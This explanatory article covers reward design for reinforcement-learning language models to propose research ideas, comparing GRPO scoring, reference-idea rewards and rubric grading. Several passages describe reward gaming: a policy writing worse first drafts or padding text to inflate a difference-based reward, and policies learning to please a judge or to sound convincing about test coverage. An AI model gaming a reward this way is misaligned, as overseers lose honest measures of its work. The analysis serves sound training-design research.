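# Reward design for training AI on open-ended scientific tasks that have no reference answer

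## Why research ideas have no single correct answer

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces an output, a scoring procedure gives the output a number (the reward), and training adjusts the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward design is choosing the scoring procedure. For language models, the text-writing programs behind chatbots, this training has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark an output right or wrong.

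Since 2025, several research groups have used the same training to teach language models to write research ideas and plans. No computer can mark a research idea right or wrong when it is proposed, so these groups use a measurable score, called a proxy reward, in place of the quality they want but cannot measure.

### Training with an answer key

Suppose a language model, called the policy, is being trained to multiply 17 by 24. It writes out a solution that ends in a number, and a short program compares that number with the correct answer, 408, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to show the policy how to multiply. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that a teacher who cannot easily demonstrate a correct solution can often still check the final result, and the policy then learns how to reach it by making attempts and receiving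 grades.

This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its scores from a model that has learned people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the older method, explains that its hard part is estimating what people want from noisy comparisons. The survey adds that a checker's scores have little noise, but correct answers may be rare, and the policy has to produce some by chance before it can improve.

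A common algorithm for turning scores into training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and GRPO gives each answer an "advantage", a measure of how it did against its own group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the policy answers the multiplication four times, with 398, 418, 408 and 406. Only 408 is correct, so the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.0625 for each wrong answer and 0.5625 for the right one. Their average is 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.43. Dividing each reward's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives the third answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. (*Klear-Reasoner*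 (2025) averages the squared distances over the number of answers, as here; dividing by one fewer gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, with the same ranking.) Training then makes every token, or small piece of text, in the third answer more likely and those in the other three less likely.

GRPO limits each update in two ways. It clips the update, so that the policy gains nothing further from pushing a token's probability beyond a narrow band around its old value. It also applies a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Developers use this penalty partly to limit over-optimization, which is training past the point where quality still rises with the proxy reward. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 mathematics questions, and the resulting model outperformed the one it started from on every benchmark they tried.

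This arithmetic doesn't require an answer key, because GRPO accepts any number as a score. In *DeepSeekMath*, the score came from a reward model, a model that supplies the training score, which the researchers had trained on judgments of correctness. A developer can also prompt an ordinary language model to rate research ideas from 0 to 1 and use those ratings, but the differences between them don't mean the same thing as differences between scores based on correctness.

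| Group of four | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the sum | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, 1.73, −0.58 |
| Ideas with nearly equal ratings | 0.64, 0.65, 0.66, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.007 | −1.41, 0, 1.41, 0 |
| Ideas with very different ratings | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 | −1.41, 0, 1.41, 0 |

The last two groups train the policy equally strongly. A textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among GRPO's biases, because dividing by the standard deviation favours questions on which the answers vary little. This does limited harm for the multiplication, since any difference in reward separates a right answer from a wrong one, and a group that is all right or all wrong has advantages of zero. When a judge rates ideas, a gap of 0.01 may be an accident of wording, yet it can train the policy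 as strongly as a much larger gap.

Answer keys can also be faulty, and programming shows this better than arithmetic. A coding task usually comes with a few tests, each an input and the output it should produce. A correct program must pass them, but an incorrect one can pass too, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public sets of training tasks in which 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These errors do not average out, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. Still, each coding task has a correct output, and engineers can check for it more reliably by writing more tests. One popular set has three tests per task, and its hardened version has about a hundred. Nobody knows how to write such additional tests for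 a research idea.

### What a research question lacks

*Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad et al., 2025) uses an invented example in which the question is how to make language models reason more reliably on problems unlike their training examples. One possible answer combines familiar techniques. The model writes out its steps, several solutions are sampled and checked for agreement, and the model is trained further on synthetic chains of reasoning. Another answer starts from causal inference, looks for features that stay stable when the data change, and adds a symbolic reasoning module. If these two proposals and two more formed a GRPO group, each would need a reward, but there is no reference answer to score them against.

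Both proposals may work, and so may dozens that nobody has listed. The familiar approach could still work if the causal one does, whereas 398 must be wrong if 408 is right.

The value of research ideas may also take years to appear, while training requires scores immediately. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, observed that scientists have often published findings that others overlooked, and that entered the science only when someone uncovered or rediscovered them, though he gives no rate. Any score given while such a finding was neglected would have marked it as worthless.

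Testing either proposal is also expensive, because someone has to build it and run experiments. GRPO needs a reward for every answer in every group, which at DeepSeek's settings would mean about 9.2 million rewards for a single pass through the questions. A program that compares two numbers can easily produce that many, but laboratory work can't. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the cost of failed experiments is why researchers in biology and medicine are especially wary of risky ideas.

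The last gap is specific to research. A novel idea is by definition absent from the published record, so searching the record can rule out an idea but never confirm one. Matching the reference answer proves that a multiplication is correct, but matching a published idea proves that a research idea is old. *DeepInnovator* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that scientific innovation has no "oracle verifiers".

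Reviewers can still check a research plan for errors when there is no single correct answer. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* has a language model search solutions for errors instead of certifying them as correct, on the grounds that certifying correctness is a stronger claim than identifying one specific error. A reviewer can similarly show that a research plan contradicts itself, needs data that do not exist, or repeats a known paper, but a plan without these flaws may still not be worth carrying out.

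### Ill-structured problems

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six marks of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, together with a mechanizable way of applying it. The rest concern whether the solver can represent the possible states, moves and relevant knowledge, whether that representation predicts the real world accurately, and whether the computation is feasible. Finding a proof in formal logic meets the first requirement because a mechanical proof checker exists, but an architect designing a house starts with no definite test of success and no fixed stock of shapes and materials. Drawings and models also predict the finished building imperfectly. Simon gives the example of Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, which often leaked, though Wright presumably did not intend them to.

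Simon held that AI could deal with ill-structured problems without any new kind of process, and that no real boundary separates them from well-structured ones. On his account, problems become well structured only while someone prepares them for a solver. Even chess needs this preparation. The best move is well defined in principle, but no program can compute it in practice, so the program maximizes an approximate evaluation function, which is in effect a proxy reward. The program can find the maximum of that function and still be far from the winning move.

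Simon's architect makes the problem manageable by dividing the house into parts, each with its own requirements. The heating system, for example, must keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside. Each part is then a fairly well-structured problem, though the whole remains ill structured. Simon acknowledged that the architect may neglect how the parts interact, that a late decision may violate a requirement an earlier one had met, and that the architect may never think of some relevant criteria. Scoring a research plan against a list of separate requirements carries the same risks.

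### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

Researchers often say that open-ended tasks lack ground truth, an independently correct answer to compare an output with. They use the phrase for three different situations, and a reward that suits one can fail in another.

Some scientific questions have a correct answer that nobody knows yet. A protein has a three-dimensional structure before any laboratory has worked it out, and structural biologists can test a proposed model against x-ray data. Two teams with incompatible models of the same structure cannot both be right. In such cases the true score can be obtained, but getting it is slow and expensive. A cheaper score is good to the extent that it predicts the true one.

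House design and the question about reliable reasoning both have many acceptable answers, and more time or money would not narrow them down to one. An answer key with a single entry therefore marks down good answers that differ from it.

The quality of an idea can also depend on what the judge is trying to achieve. Bao and colleagues asked scientists who had recently posted preprints to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' papers, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. Their willingness to adopt an idea depended more than twice as strongly on how likely they thought it was to be true as on its novelty (coefficients of 0.31 and 0.12). The preference for safe ideas was strongest in biology and medicine and weakest in social science. So a biologist and a sociologist could agree on how novel and how probable an idea is and still disagree on whether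 to pursue it.

Disagreement among judges is not strong evidence that their aims differ. In the same study, reviewers of 26,731 conference submissions agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Differing aims would produce a figure like that, but so would haste or factual mistakes.

A single project can contain all three situations. It may be unknown whether the causal method raises accuracy on a particular test, and running the experiment would settle that. The experiment would not settle which method to try, since many are acceptable, or whether a gain in accuracy is worth more than an explanation of why models fail, since that depends on who is asking.

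### How often good answers converge

Even when many answers are acceptable, scientists can converge on the same ones. Merton studied "multiples", discoveries that several scientists make independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 cases in 1922, and Merton wrote of thousands in the historical record. He argued that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators attend to the problem. In a 1961 paper, quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". If he was right, the idea in a published paper is some evidence of where existing knowledge was leading the field, not just one researcher's preferences, which is a reason to use it as a yardstick.

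Merton qualified this in two ways. Historians count the scientists who made a discovery but usually do not know how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so a discovery is "inevitable" only under conditions that nobody has identified well. Scientists have also sometimes made the same error independently.

Lists of famous cases also cannot show how common independent discovery is. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of later research, puts the rate at roughly 2 to 3% of projects. Part of the evidence is a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% of whom had already been beaten to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project is about 2.5%. The review also uses a near-complete record of protein structures from 1999 to 2017, in which 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.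 If an abandoned idea had a constant 2 to 3% chance each year of being published by someone else, it would have a 54 to 67% chance of remaining unpublished after twenty years. Ideas whose importance is visible in advance attract more competitors, and at an illustrative 10% a year, the chance of remaining unpublished falls to 12%.

*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) comes closer to Merton's view, finding in more than 40 million articles that breakthroughs tend to appear as multiples. But it counts papers as multiples when they independently displace the same earlier reference, which identifies work that serves the same purpose. Two quite different methods could meet this criterion, so the result is about as consistent with many acceptable answers as with convergence on one.

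None of these figures measures how often researchers given the same problem arrive at the same idea, which is what a reward designer needs to know. Two teams that study the same protein ought to find the same structure, so the 2.9% mostly measures how often teams choose the same problem. In training, the policy receives the problem, or at least the literature that led to it, and only the approach remains open. A match with the published idea should therefore be more likely than 2 or 3%, but how much more likely is unknown and presumably depends on how tightly the problem constrains its solutions. There is also some evidence that scientists who start from a common literature drift apart when they are separated. New Things Under the Sun describes a study of the First World War, which cut scientists on the two sides off from each other's journals. The titles of American papers grew steadily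 less similar to those from the Central Powers.

### Novelty and value

A reward for ideas also has to measure novelty and value. Shahhosseini and colleagues, following the philosopher Margaret Boden, define creativity as requiring both. Novelty is how far an idea departs from existing knowledge, and value is whether it is correct, plausible, feasible or useful. A random string of technical terms is novel but has no value, while a proposal to repeat last year's experiment may have value but very little novelty.

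Since the definition makes novelty and value jointly necessary, a reward that multiplies them fits it better than one that averages them. Averaging gives an absurd proposal with novelty 1 and value 0 a score of 0.5, the same as a proposal that scores 0.5 on both. Multiplying gives them 0 and 0.25. But multiplication requires a reliable value score, and establishing value takes years and experiments. Novelty and value also tend to conflict in practice. In the ratings that Bao and colleagues gathered, scientists judged ideas more probable but less novel the more the ideas resembled their own. How a reward weights the two therefore determines what kind of science it favors.

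AI developers hope to automate much of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, but a good deal of it is just as hard to check. A program can measure whether a new training method reduces a known misbehaviour on a given test, but not whether the test covers the misbehaviour that will matter in a more capable system. A policy that had learned to sound convincing about the test's coverage would be worse than no help.

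Developers have tried four substitutes for the missing answer key. A reward model can compare the policy's idea with a reference idea, taken from one published paper that the policy does not see, as Fan and colleagues do. It can separately check each item in a rubric, a list of requirements drawn from a paper, and return the share that the output satisfies. It can learn from researchers' past preferences to predict which ideas they will value. Developers can also have the idea carried out and use the measured result as the score, which is called an execution reward.

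## The case for comparing a new idea with one published idea

A published idea gives developers something close to an answer key. They identify the problem a paper addressed and give the policy that problem without the solution. The reward model then scores how closely the policy's idea agrees with the paper's.

Three research groups described this kind of training in 2026. Fan and colleagues reward a policy for revising its drafts towards the reference idea. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of language models to decide whether the two ideas match. *MoRI* (Gu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calculates how close the ideas are from word probabilities and a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, without a judge.

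### Why resemblance is easier to judge

A model needs to know the whole literature to judge whether an idea is novel, including papers that appeared after its training ended, but it can judge whether the idea resembles a particular paper from the two texts it is given. Salimi and colleagues base their reward on this difference, claiming that language models detect similarity more reliably than novelty. They cite work by Zheng and colleagues (2023) on language models as judges of chatbots, so for research ideas the claim rests more on plausibility than on measurement.

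A reference idea also gives the judge a fixed point of comparison. When a model rates ideas from 0 to 1 without one, a rating of 0.65 has no fixed meaning, and it can shift with an idea's length or confident tone. Fan and colleagues worry that a policy trained on such ratings will learn to write whatever the judge rates highly. With a reference, the judge answers a more factual question, whether the proposal uses the same mechanism as the reference, and anyone can check the answer against the texts. A fluent but empty proposal should score badly because it lacks the details needed to match a specific method.

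Papers are also plentiful. Each one pairs a problem with a solution, and developers can extract both without paying experts to label anything. One study in the previous section covered more than 40 million articles, so there are millions of potential pairs. Far fewer are usable, because a policy whose original training included a paper may earn the reward by reproducing a memorized solution. Fan and colleagues therefore trained on 1,012 papers, all from after March 2025, and Salimi and colleagues trained on 2,476, after removing those from before their model's knowledge cutoff. Gu and colleagues drew on about 4,000 papers but describe a split by date only for their test papers. Newer models will have been trained on more of the literature, so some existing pairs will become unusable with each generation.

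Fan and colleagues call their task "next idea prediction", which suggests a more ambitious argument. Language models learn much of what they can do by predicting the next word. The word an author chose is rarely the only good one, but a model that predicts enough such words learns grammar and many facts. A policy that learns to predict what researchers did next might similarly learn how good research proceeds, even if some good alternatives receive lower rewards. The argument is stronger if Merton was right that different researchers tend to arrive at the same discoveries.

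This argument holds only if the quirks of individual papers cancel out. Some will, since one paper's odd choice of technique is unlikely to recur in the next thousand. But traits that published papers share, such as fashions and a preference for safe topics, won't cancel out, and the policy will learn them along with whatever makes the papers good.

The reference ideas also have to be good. Salimi and colleagues started from papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and kept roughly the half with the highest review scores. They then had a language model remove surveys and papers that only evaluate existing methods. Their reward therefore depends on the judgement of peer reviewers, who agreed on the better of two papers only 61% of the time (see the previous section). Fan and colleagues collected their papers from arXiv, a preprint server that does not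 require peer review, so some of their reference ideas may never have been reviewed, even though they describe the reference their reward model uses as peer-reviewed and validated.

### DeepInnovator: rewarding better drafts

In Fan and colleagues' system, DeepInnovator, a language model extracts the research idea from each target paper to serve as the reference idea. It then extracts the central idea of every paper that the target cites. These cited ideas are grouped into clusters of similar work. The model identifies which ideas within a cluster refine or vary others, and which ideas from different clusters combine or conflict. From these relationships, it generates observations about gaps and contradictions, rising and declining topics, and possible links between distant fields. The policy receives this summary instead of the full papers, which would not fit into its input.

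The 1,012 training papers are split between computer science (433), statistics (204), mathematics (194) and quantitative finance (181). The policy is Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Alibaba. The scorer is Qwen-plus, another Alibaba model, which the researchers prompted to do the scoring.

In training, the policy writes a first draft of an idea. A separate comment model criticizes it, the policy revises it, and the cycle repeats, with the settings allowing up to six drafts. After each revision the scorer receives the old draft, the new draft and the reference idea, and gives each draft a score between 0 and 1. The reward for that step is the new score minus the old one. The reward for the whole sequence is the sum of the steps:

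R = [s(1) − s(0)] + [s(2) − s(1)] + … + [s(K) − s(K−1)]

Here s(0) is the score of the first draft and s(K) is the score of the last. GRPO compares R across eight sequences that start from the same digest.

Fan and colleagues say that this design avoids reliance on a single "ground truth" because it rewards progress between drafts. Their prompt for the scorer is hard to reconcile with this claim. In it they ask "how close each of the two ideas is to the ground truth idea", which is one idea from one paper, and they define a higher score as better alignment with that idea. The prompt also lists warning signs, such as technical terms that the draft never connects or no mention of practical difficulties, so a draft can gain something by becoming more concrete.

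Suppose the published paper took a causal approach to the previous section's question about making language models reason more reliably on unfamiliar problems. One policy starts by sampling several solutions and checking whether they agree, then moves towards causal features over three drafts, and its score rises. Another policy starts from the same draft and develops it into a careful, well-specified version of the sampling approach. Its idea improves at least as much but gets hardly any closer to the paper, so it earns little beyond the reward for avoiding the warning signs. The claim that a policy can earn a reward without reaching the reference idea is therefore true only in a narrow sense, because the policy still has to move towards that idea to earn much.

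The reference idea may also reach the policy indirectly, through the comments the policy uses to revise its draft. Fan and colleagues keep the comment model out of the scoring to guard against reward hacking, and describe its comments as an analysis of the draft in the context of the literature. However, the comment model's prompt includes the target paper's idea as an example of "a typical true idea". The model has to decide whether the draft comes from real published work and give three to five specific reasons. The prompt has no instruction to avoid hinting at the target paper's idea.

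### What the step rewards add up to

If the scorer always gives the same draft the same score, nearly everything in the formula for R cancels. The score s(1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every other score between the first and the last. What remains is:

R = s(K) − s(0)

The total reward is the last score minus the first, whatever happened in between. Two sequences that end with the same idea can therefore earn very different rewards if their first scores differ. The scores below are given out of ten to make them easier to read.

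| Scores of the three drafts | Step rewards | Total | Advantage if these two formed a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 7 | 2 and 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 1, 6, 7 | 5 and 1 | 6 | +1 |

The second sequence receives twice the reward because its first draft was worse. GRPO applies the advantage to every token in the sequence, so training makes the poor first draft more likely along with the good revisions, and makes the better first draft in the other sequence less likely.

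Subtracting a starting score does no harm when the policy cannot influence that score. If all eight sequences in a group began from one shared draft, the subtraction would lower all eight rewards equally, and GRPO would cancel this shift when it subtracted the group's mean. In DeepInnovator the policy writes its own first draft, so it can raise its reward by writing a first draft that scores lower.

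The cancellation is only approximate in practice because the scorer rates each middle draft twice, first as the new draft and then as the old one. In the sequence 4, 6, 7, suppose the scorer gives the second draft 6 beside the first but only 5 beside the better third draft. The steps are then 2 and 2, and the total is 4 instead of 3. Random inconsistencies would add noise. A steady tendency to score a draft lower beside a better one would be worse, because every middle draft would add a small bonus and the policy would get more reward by spreading its improvements over more steps.

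Fan and colleagues do not report how consistent the scores are. They did test whether Qwen-plus could distinguish published ideas from generated ones, and it correctly classified about 81% of the published ideas and 75% of the generated ones. That is some evidence that the scorer can detect differences in substance, but it doesn't show that a draft gets the same score in two different comparisons.

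They noticed one form of the problem with first drafts. Early in training, extremely short first ideas led to larger improvements, and later the policy wrote longer and longer text to keep being rewarded for improvement. They then penalized ideas with fewer than 3,000 or more than 5,000 characters. This stops the policy from starting with a two-sentence idea, but a vague first draft of 3,000 characters still earns a higher reward than a good one.

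A direct test would compare first drafts from before and after training, but Fan and colleagues do not report one. They do show that the trained policy's later drafts usually beat its first, with most of the gain coming in the second and third drafts. Either better revisions or worse first drafts could produce this pattern. Even if the first drafts did get worse, the final ideas still beat the untrained model's in their evaluations. A decline would matter most to a user who asks for an idea once and takes the first answer.

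Rewarding only the last draft's score would remove the incentive. The reward would then simply measure closeness to the reference idea, and talk of progress between drafts would no longer obscure this.

### Debate as Reward: match or no match

Salimi and colleagues give their policy much less information. A language model reads a paper's title and abstract and writes a research question, ideally under 20 words, that states the problem without revealing any of the solution. In their example, an invented paper uses a graph neural network, a program that learns from networks of connected points, to predict how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. The question is how to predict binding more efficiently without hand-engineered features, and it does not mention graphs.

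The policy is a compressed version of the same Qwen model that DeepInnovator starts from. It writes a single proposal instead of a sequence of drafts, so it has no first-draft score to lower.

Three copies of a larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, then judge the proposal. Each is given the question, the paper's abstract and the proposal. Two of them, the "analysts", list the core elements of the paper's method, such as its algorithms and assumptions, and identify which of these the proposal contains, omits or contradicts. They must ignore datasets, performance measures and experimental set-ups, because two groups could test the same idea in different ways. The analysts read each other's arguments and may revise their conclusions. In one case that Salimi and colleagues describe, an analyst leaned towards rejecting a proposal for leaving out several details, then accepted the other's argument that they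 were secondary. The third copy, the "evaluator", reads the whole discussion and returns 1 for a match or 0 for no match.

A yes-or-no reward avoids the weakness of numerical ratings under GRPO, because rewards within a group differ only when some answers match and others don't. Salimi and colleagues also use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which gives each answer the same total weight in the update regardless of length, so padding brings no advantage.

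The paper describes its reward as strict, but defines a "match" fairly generously. Its instructions tell the evaluator to accept a proposal that captures the reference paper's main idea, even if some of the main parts differ. This partly answers the objection that a single reference is too narrow, since many detailed designs can share one central idea. But a proposal based on sampling and agreement still gets 0 if the reference takes a causal approach, however good the proposal is.

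The price of a yes-or-no reward is that it can be rare. The policy learns nothing from a question when none of the group's answers match. With groups of eight, as here, and an illustrative 5% chance that any one proposal matches, the chance of at least one match is:

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

The policy would then learn nothing from about two thirds of the questions on a given pass. The true proportion could be higher, because Salimi and colleagues tuned the judge to avoid false matches, which makes it miss many real ones. They can compensate with repetition, since judging a proposal takes only computing time. With 2,476 papers, groups of eight and the 15 passes listed in their settings, the judge assesses about 297,000 proposals in a full run, far too many for a reward that needs a laboratory or a panel of professors.

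They concede that the reward may favour ideas that resemble well-known literature over more radical ones.

### MoRI: calculating closeness without a judge

Gu and colleagues consider judges expensive and easy to exploit, so they avoid them in training. They also divide a research idea into more parts than the other groups do. A language model extracts three parts from each ICLR paper: the context (the topic, background and main references), the motivation (the gap in earlier work and the principles that guide the solution) and the method. The model also rewrites the method's formulas in ordinary language so that the policy does not learn one author's choice of symbols.

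Papers rarely record the reasoning that led from the motivation to the method, so the researchers had to invent it. Gu and colleagues describe a procedure in which one model reasons freely from the context, and another, given the published method, rewrites that reasoning in hindsight so that it arrives at the method. The policy first learns to imitate these reconstructions, using half of the papers.

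Reinforcement learning then uses about 2,000 papers from the other half. The policy receives the context and the paper's real motivation, then writes out its reasoning, followed by a method. Two measures determine the reward.

The first is entropy-aware information gain, which scores the reasoning by how much it helps to predict the text of the published method. Write x for the context, m for the motivation, z for the policy's reasoning and r(t) for token number t of the published method. The gain at that token is:

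g(t) = log P_policy(r(t), given x, m, z and the earlier tokens) − log P_start(r(t), given x, m and the earlier tokens)

P_start is the probability that the model assigned to a token after the imitation stage, without the new reasoning. Suppose the next token of the published method is part of a technique's name. If the starting model gave it a probability of 0.02 and the policy gives it 0.10 after reasoning, the gain is the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.61.

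Most tokens in a paper are easy to predict and have little to do with the idea. Gu and colleagues therefore calculate the entropy at each position, which measures how uncertain the starting model was about the next token:

H(t) = −Σ P_start(v) log P_start(v), summed over every possible token v

The filter keeps the quarter of positions with the highest entropy, and the information gain is the average of g(t) over those positions. The filter favors technical content, though far from exclusively. It selected 34.2% of substantive technical terms, compared with 14.5% of common words and 5.5% of predictable tokens such as numbers.

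However, high entropy also means that the starting model spread its probability over many continuations, and at some of those points the paper's authors could reasonably have made a different choice. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that scientifically valid methods can differ in wording, and say that this makes rewards based directly on the probability of the reference text noisy. Their filter removes the noise from routine phrases but keeps, and may even concentrate, the noise from these open choices.

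The two probabilities also come from different models, because the policy keeps changing while the starting model stays fixed. Part of the gain may therefore come from earlier training rather than from the reasoning being scored. This matters less within a GRPO group, since all the answers come from the same policy and differ only in their reasoning.

Information gain does not look at the method that the policy finally writes. That falls to contrastive semantic gain. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. With E for the embedding and y for the policy's method, the gain is:

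semantic gain = cos(E(y), E(r)) − cos(E(x and m), E(r))

The second term corrects for the resemblance between a problem statement and its solution. A paper about causal features for language models shares much of its vocabulary with the question it answers, so a policy could score moderately well on similarity by repeating the question. Subtracting the question's own similarity to the paper leaves such a policy with a reward of about zero.

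Like DeepInnovator's reward, this one subtracts the score of a starting point. Here the starting point is the context and motivation taken from the paper, so the policy cannot increase its gain by making them worse.

Gu and colleagues convert both gains into four levels, so that small fluctuations earn nothing:

| Level | Information gain | Semantic gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.0 | below 0.01 |
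| 0.5 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 to 2.0 | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| 1 | 2.0 or more | 0.1 or more |

An information gain of 1.0 means that the reasoning made the selected tokens about 2.7 times as probable on average (a geometric average, since the formula averages logarithms). The total reward is:

R = α × valid × (0.3 × information level + 0.7 × semantic level)

The factor "valid" is 0 if the reasoning is shorter than 1,000 characters or contains headings that belong in the finished method, and 1 otherwise. The factor α reduces the reward for short reasoning. If L is the average length of the reasoning before reinforcement learning, then:

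α = 1 − 0.5 × (L − length of z) ÷ L, with a maximum of 1

Suppose the average information gain is 1.61, which gives a level of 0.8. Suppose also that the similarity to the published method is 0.73 for the policy's method and 0.70 for the problem statement. The semantic gain is then 0.03, which gives a level of 0.5, and the reward is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59. If the reasoning was half the usual length, α is 0.75 and the reward falls to 0.44.

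The two measures are meant to offset each other's weaknesses. Information gain favours reasoning that leads to the paper's particular technical choices, but it can reward a list of relevant terms that never forms a proposal. Semantic gain favours a method that is about the right thing overall, but a vague text can achieve that. In an early comparison, semantic gain alone came within 0.1 points of the combination on a five-point quality scale, while information gain alone did much worse and became unstable. Most of the useful signal seems to come from semantic gain, the simpler measure, which scores overall similarity to one published method.

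### How much the policy knows in advance

The three groups directly influence how likely a policy is to arrive at the published idea when it starts from the same problem, because they decide how much of the paper to reveal.

| | What the policy receives | What earns the reward | Papers used in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | A digest of the ideas in every paper the target cites | Drafts that move closer to the reference idea | 1,012 |
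| Salimi and colleagues | A question, ideally under 20 words | A match with the paper's core method | 2,476 |
| Gu and colleagues | The topic, background, main references and real motivation | Reasoning that predicts the method, and a method with a similar meaning | About 2,000 |

A 20-word question can have many sensible answers, so a mismatch with the paper is weak evidence against the policy's answer. If the answer does match, the policy has found the paper's approach largely on its own.

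A reference list considerably narrows the range of ideas the policy has to search. Authors cite the work they build on, so a paper that applies a technique from statistics to finance will usually cite both literatures. Given that list, the policy still has to work out how to combine the earlier work, but a human researcher facing the open problem would also have had to find it.

Supplying the published paper's motivation narrows the task further, because the motivation includes the principles behind the solution. Fewer good answers fit, so distance from the published method is a fairer reason for a low score. But choosing the motivation is a large part of having a research idea, and here it is already supplied. On a new topic, the trained MoRI system has to propose its own motivation, which it learned to do by imitation and was never rewarded for during reinforcement learning.

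The designs therefore involve a trade-off that would remain even with better judges. When a developer reveals more of the paper, the published idea becomes a fairer standard, but less of the idea is left for the policy to come up with.

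## The case for grading against rubrics taken from papers

When the reward measures closeness to one published idea, a good plan that takes another route receives little or no reward. To avoid this, the developer can extract a rubric from the paper, listing requirements that any good plan should meet. The reward is then the share of those requirements that the policy's plan satisfies.

The sampling plan and the causal plan both aim to make language models reason more reliably on unfamiliar problems, but they have no method in common. Both still need test problems that the model did not see in training and a comparison with a simpler method given the same computing time. A grader can check for these without deciding which approach is better, so both plans can earn a high reward.

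Goel, Hazra and colleagues developed this approach at Meta in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). They compare it to an apprenticeship, in which a supervisor sets a goal and criticizes the student's plan before anyone runs an experiment. They accept that the supervisor will sometimes be wrong, but argue that imperfect scores are good enough for training if better plans tend to score higher.

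### From a paper to ten requirements

Two language models turn each paper into a training example. Llama-4-Maverick, from Meta, reads the paper and describes up to three insights that seem new to it. For each insight, it writes a research goal, which sets out the problem and constraints the paper's authors faced. It also writes 15 candidate rubric items and a reference solution, which summarizes the authors' approach. Claude-4-Sonnet, from Anthropic, cuts the 15 items to 10, partly to remove overlap, and selects the best example from each paper.

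The policy receives only the goal. The grader receives the goal, the plan, the rubric and the reference solution, with an instruction that the plan may make different choices if they are valid. (Leaving out the reference solution made the results slightly worse.)

Goel and colleagues could build large training sets because no expert has to write or label anything. They extracted 6,872 goals from machine-learning papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, 6,573 from arXiv preprints in eight subjects, and a further set from medical papers. They trained a separate policy on each set. They did not limit the training papers to those that appeared after the policy's original training, so the policy may have remembered some of the solutions. To guard against this, they tested on preprints from August and September 2025, which appeared after the models they studied.

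### How the grader scores a plan

For each rubric item, the grader finds the part of the plan that addresses it and checks that part against seven general guidelines, which are the same for every goal:

1. It covers everything the item asks for.
2. It explains in specific detail how to do it.
3. It has no important flaw that the plan overlooks.
4. It gives good reasons for the chosen approach.
5. It takes no more money or effort than necessary.
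6. It raises no ethical problem.
7. It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

The grader lists the guidelines that the plan violates on that item. The item counts as satisfied only if the list is empty. The reward is then:

reward = satisfied items ÷ total items − format penalty

The format penalty is 1 if the final plan runs over 750 words or isn't enclosed in the required tags, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies four of its ten rubric items earns 0.4, or −0.6 if it is too long.

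The guidelines make it harder to earn credit by merely mentioning a requirement. For example, calling a plan scalable doesn't satisfy the scalability item without an explanation of how it would scale. The seventh guideline also addresses Simon's worry about neglecting how the parts interact.

But the rule gives no partial credit, so a sound but slightly wasteful answer to an item gets the same zero as no answer. Human experts were much more lenient, even though they were told to fail an item for any weakness. They passed about 74% of items in the untrained model's plans for 100 machine-learning goals, while Claude-4-Sonnet passed 23% on the full test set of 685 goals.

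### Why a copy of the starting model can grade

The grader is a frozen copy of the policy, Alibaba's Qwen-3-30B, as it was before training. The grader knows no more about research than the policy did at the start, so it may seem odd that the policy could learn from it.

The grader, a copy of the policy, has an advantage because it is given the rubric. To write a good plan, the policy has to include, without prompting, details such as a rule for when an automated process should stop. The grader is given an item requiring such a rule and only has to check whether the plan contains a workable one. The item comes from people who finished the project and learned what mattered, so the reward carries information that neither copy had. If the policy were also given the rubric, it could answer the items one by one and would not learn to anticipate them.

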